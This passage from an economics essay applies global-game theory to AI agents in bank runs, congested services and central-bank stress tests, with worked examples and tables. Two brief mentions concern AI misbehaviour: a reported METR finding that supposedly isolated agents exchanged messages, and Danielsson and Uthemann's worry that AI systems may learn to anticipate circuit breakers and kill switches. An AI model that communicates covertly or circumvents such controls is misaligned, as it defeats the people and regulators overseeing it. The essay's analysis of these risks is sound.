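Suppose three providers run 50%, 30% and 20% of the agents, and all the agents of one provider receive the same signal. Two randomly chosen agents share a signal with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so any cut-off between 0.31 and 0.69 is possible. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the range widens to 0.17 to 0.83. A regulator could do this calculation with market shares alone, but the result would overstate the problem if a provider's agents also used their customers' data.

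Agents from separate providers can still share information by passing it to one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. An analyst who treats agents as independent therefore needs evidence that they cannot communicate, and the system's design documents may not be enough.

Shared information also makes correlation easy to mismeasure. For example, agents might play the investment game every day, with a state that varies between days with a standard deviation of 1. Public information has a total precision of 100, and each agent's private signal has a precision of 10. Measured over many days, the agents' estimates have a correlation of 0.999 and a spread of about 1, which would seem to guarantee a single equilibrium.

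But almost all of this variation is public. On a given day, once everyone has seen the public information, the estimates have a correlation of only 0.09 and a spread of 0.03. Guaranteeing a unique equilibrium would require a spread of 0.36, and on days when the public information points to a state near 1/2, the game has several equilibria. The analyst therefore has to remove the agents' common knowledge before measuring how their types vary.

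### The same agents in two deployments

The three-part types above can show how similarity matters in two deployments, with a bonus or penalty of size 1. In the first, agents decide whether to withdraw deposits, and each withdrawal gives the others more reason to withdraw. In the second, agents decide whether to use a service that slows down as more of them use it. The last two columns give the spread that guarantees a single equilibrium between two agents.

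| Users | Correlation | Actual spread | Needed for deposits | Needed for the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different needs | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Same needs | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 1.74 |

When users have different needs, both deployments have a single equilibrium. When users all need the same thing, the deposit agents still have a single equilibrium, because the spread needed for one falls by almost three quarters while the actual spread falls by only about half. The service agents would need more than five times their actual spread to have a single equilibrium. Their game has several equilibria if the average agent is indifferent when the other agent uses the service half the time.

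### Agents that manage deposits

The figures for deposits are too optimistic for a bank that fails when withdrawals reach a certain level. They assume that every withdrawal has the same effect, but when the bank is close to failing, a few more can make it fail. The earlier game with a bonus for reaching half the population had two equilibria even when types were independent with a spread of 1.

Danielsson and Uthemann build such a point of failure into their model of AI and financial crises. Many investors, some human and some AI, decide whether to run or stay. A crisis occurs if the share who run reaches θ, the strength of the financial system. Investors who run get 0. Those who stay pay a cost, and earn a return if there is no crisis. With private signals alone, there is a single equilibrium, in which a crisis occurs when θ is below the cost divided by the return. For example, if staying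 costs 0.5 and the return is 1, a crisis occurs when θ is below 0.5.

In the model, AI investors have more accurate private signals than humans. This does not change the critical value, but more investors join runs below it and fewer withdraw needlessly above it. AI investors also share more information, which is modeled as an increase in the precision of public signals relative to private ones. If public signals are precise enough, there are again several equilibria.

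Whether there is a single equilibrium also depends on how precise the signals are in absolute terms, not just relative to each other. With normal errors, the condition is the same as in the earlier currency attack, *A*²/*B* ≤ 2π, where *A* is the precision of public information and *B* is the precision of private information. If both are 4, *A*²/*B* is 4 and the condition holds. If AI doubles both to 8, *A*²/*B* is 8 and the condition fails. Better information can therefore bring back several equilibria even if AI improves public and private signals equally.

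Finally, AI investors are faster. In the model, a human who tries to run succeeds only with probability *p*, and one who fails gets the same payoff as an investor who stayed. AI investors always succeed. If a share μ of investors are AI, the critical value becomes

(cost/return) × ((1 − μ)*p* + μ).

With a cost of 0.5, a return of 1 and *p* = 0.6, it rises as follows.

| Share of AI investors | Crisis if θ is below |
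|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.40 |
| All | 0.50 |

The critical value rises because more of the attempted withdrawals go through. The last term in the formula is the share of investors who would get out if everybody tried. At their cut-offs, investors on average consider every outcome between zero and that share equally likely, so a larger share makes a crisis seem more likely to them at any given θ. Danielsson and Uthemann instead attribute the rise to a race to get out first. But the investors in their model all decide at the same time, and the chance of failing does not change which action is better for a human, since humans who try and fail to get out are no worse off than if they had stayed.

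Speed thus makes crises more common in this model but not harder to predict, because each share of AI investors still gives one equilibrium. Only the shared information can make the outcome indeterminate. The paper does not estimate *p*, the share of AI investors or the precision of their signals, so it identifies possible effects but not their size.

According to Infobae, Barr warned that if many customers used similar agents, bank runs could develop within minutes, faster than banks manage their cash or regulators can step in. He was speaking for himself, not for the Federal Reserve's board. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee also thinks agents could make deposits move faster, even if each agent works as intended. The committee thinks agents have seen only limited use so far in the most important financial functions, and some institutions have restricted outside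 agents' access to customer accounts.

### Agents that compete for a congested service

A large population of service agents is easier to forecast than a pair, where it matters a great deal which agent acts. The operator of a service with thousands of agents mostly cares how many act, and that number can be nearly the same in every equilibrium.

A version of Ui's proof shows this, although the bound below does not come from a published source. Suppose acting becomes less attractive in proportion to the share of others who act, and the agents' types are independent given some common state. Take two equilibria and, for each agent, multiply the change in its probability of acting by the change in its expected payoff from acting. Averaged over the agent's types, this product cannot be negative, or in one of the equilibria the agent would do better by switching to its rule from the other. But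 if total use differed much between the equilibria, congestion would make the sum of these products over all *N* agents negative. The only thing that can offset this is that an agent does not congest itself, which matters less as the population grows.

The expected share of agents acting can therefore differ between the two equilibria by at most 1/√*N* (root mean square across states). This limit is 10 percentage points for 100 agents and 1 point for 10,000, however similar the agents are. We can therefore use the theory to predict roughly how busy the service will be in equilibrium, even though we may not be able to predict which agents will use it.

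Similar agents may still fail to reach the equilibrium. In one example, the types have a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 1, with *c* = 1 and *b* = −1. All agents start with a cut-off 0.01 above the equilibrium, and in each round they all respond to the cut-off from the round before. The table shows how far their cut-off is from the equilibrium.

| Round | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
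| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | −0.004 | −0.052 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| 3 | −0.001 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.000 | −0.48 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the error disappears. With a correlation of 0.9, the agents all avoid the service when they expect it to be busy, find it quiet, and all come back. On average, use swings between about 32% and 68%, compared with an expected equilibrium share of 50%. Agents could avoid these swings by adjusting more slowly, but an agent gains nothing by slowing down alone. Messages might help here, unlike in the deposit game, because agents could agree on who goes first.

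### Testing agents together

Central banks have begun to simulate markets with many agents. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Reuters, April 2026) reported that the Bank was working with other authorities to study how agents might affect trading, and that the tests focused on "herding" that could worsen a sell-off. Business Quarter describes one such project, Project Logos, in which the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements use AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets.

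Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, addressed the subject in June in *Agents of change* (2026). *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports her concern that agents with similar training and data could "amplify volatility in stress". According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *BoE*, she called for better stress tests and suggested that authorities consider safeguards that would limit or stop the agents, such as circuit breakers or kill switches. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that rules like these will be enough, because AI systems may learn to anticipate them.

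Barr has similar worries about trading, but he thinks few traders yet let generative AI trade on its own, according to EconoTimes. People in finance also associate AI with risks other than herding. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk, and the concerns it lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing AI earnings.

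Herding in a simulation does not show that the agents' game has several equilibria. In a global game with accurate signals, the only equilibrium has nearly everyone selling at once when the state is just below the cut-off. To distinguish this from a game with several equilibria, the experimenter could repeat the scenario with the same private signals but change what the agents initially expect of one another. If the outcomes differ, they depend on the agents' expectations as well as their information.

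Danielsson and Uthemann go further and suggest connecting the authorities' AI systems directly to private firms' systems. An authority could ask each firm's system how it would respond to a policy, combine the answers, send them back and ask again until the answers stopped changing. These are repeated best responses, so the answers are sure to converge if best responses are a contraction. Otherwise, the result may depend on the authority's first question, just as the first guess determined the outcome in the earlier example with closely spaced types. Sending the combined answers to every firm would also give them all a new public signal.
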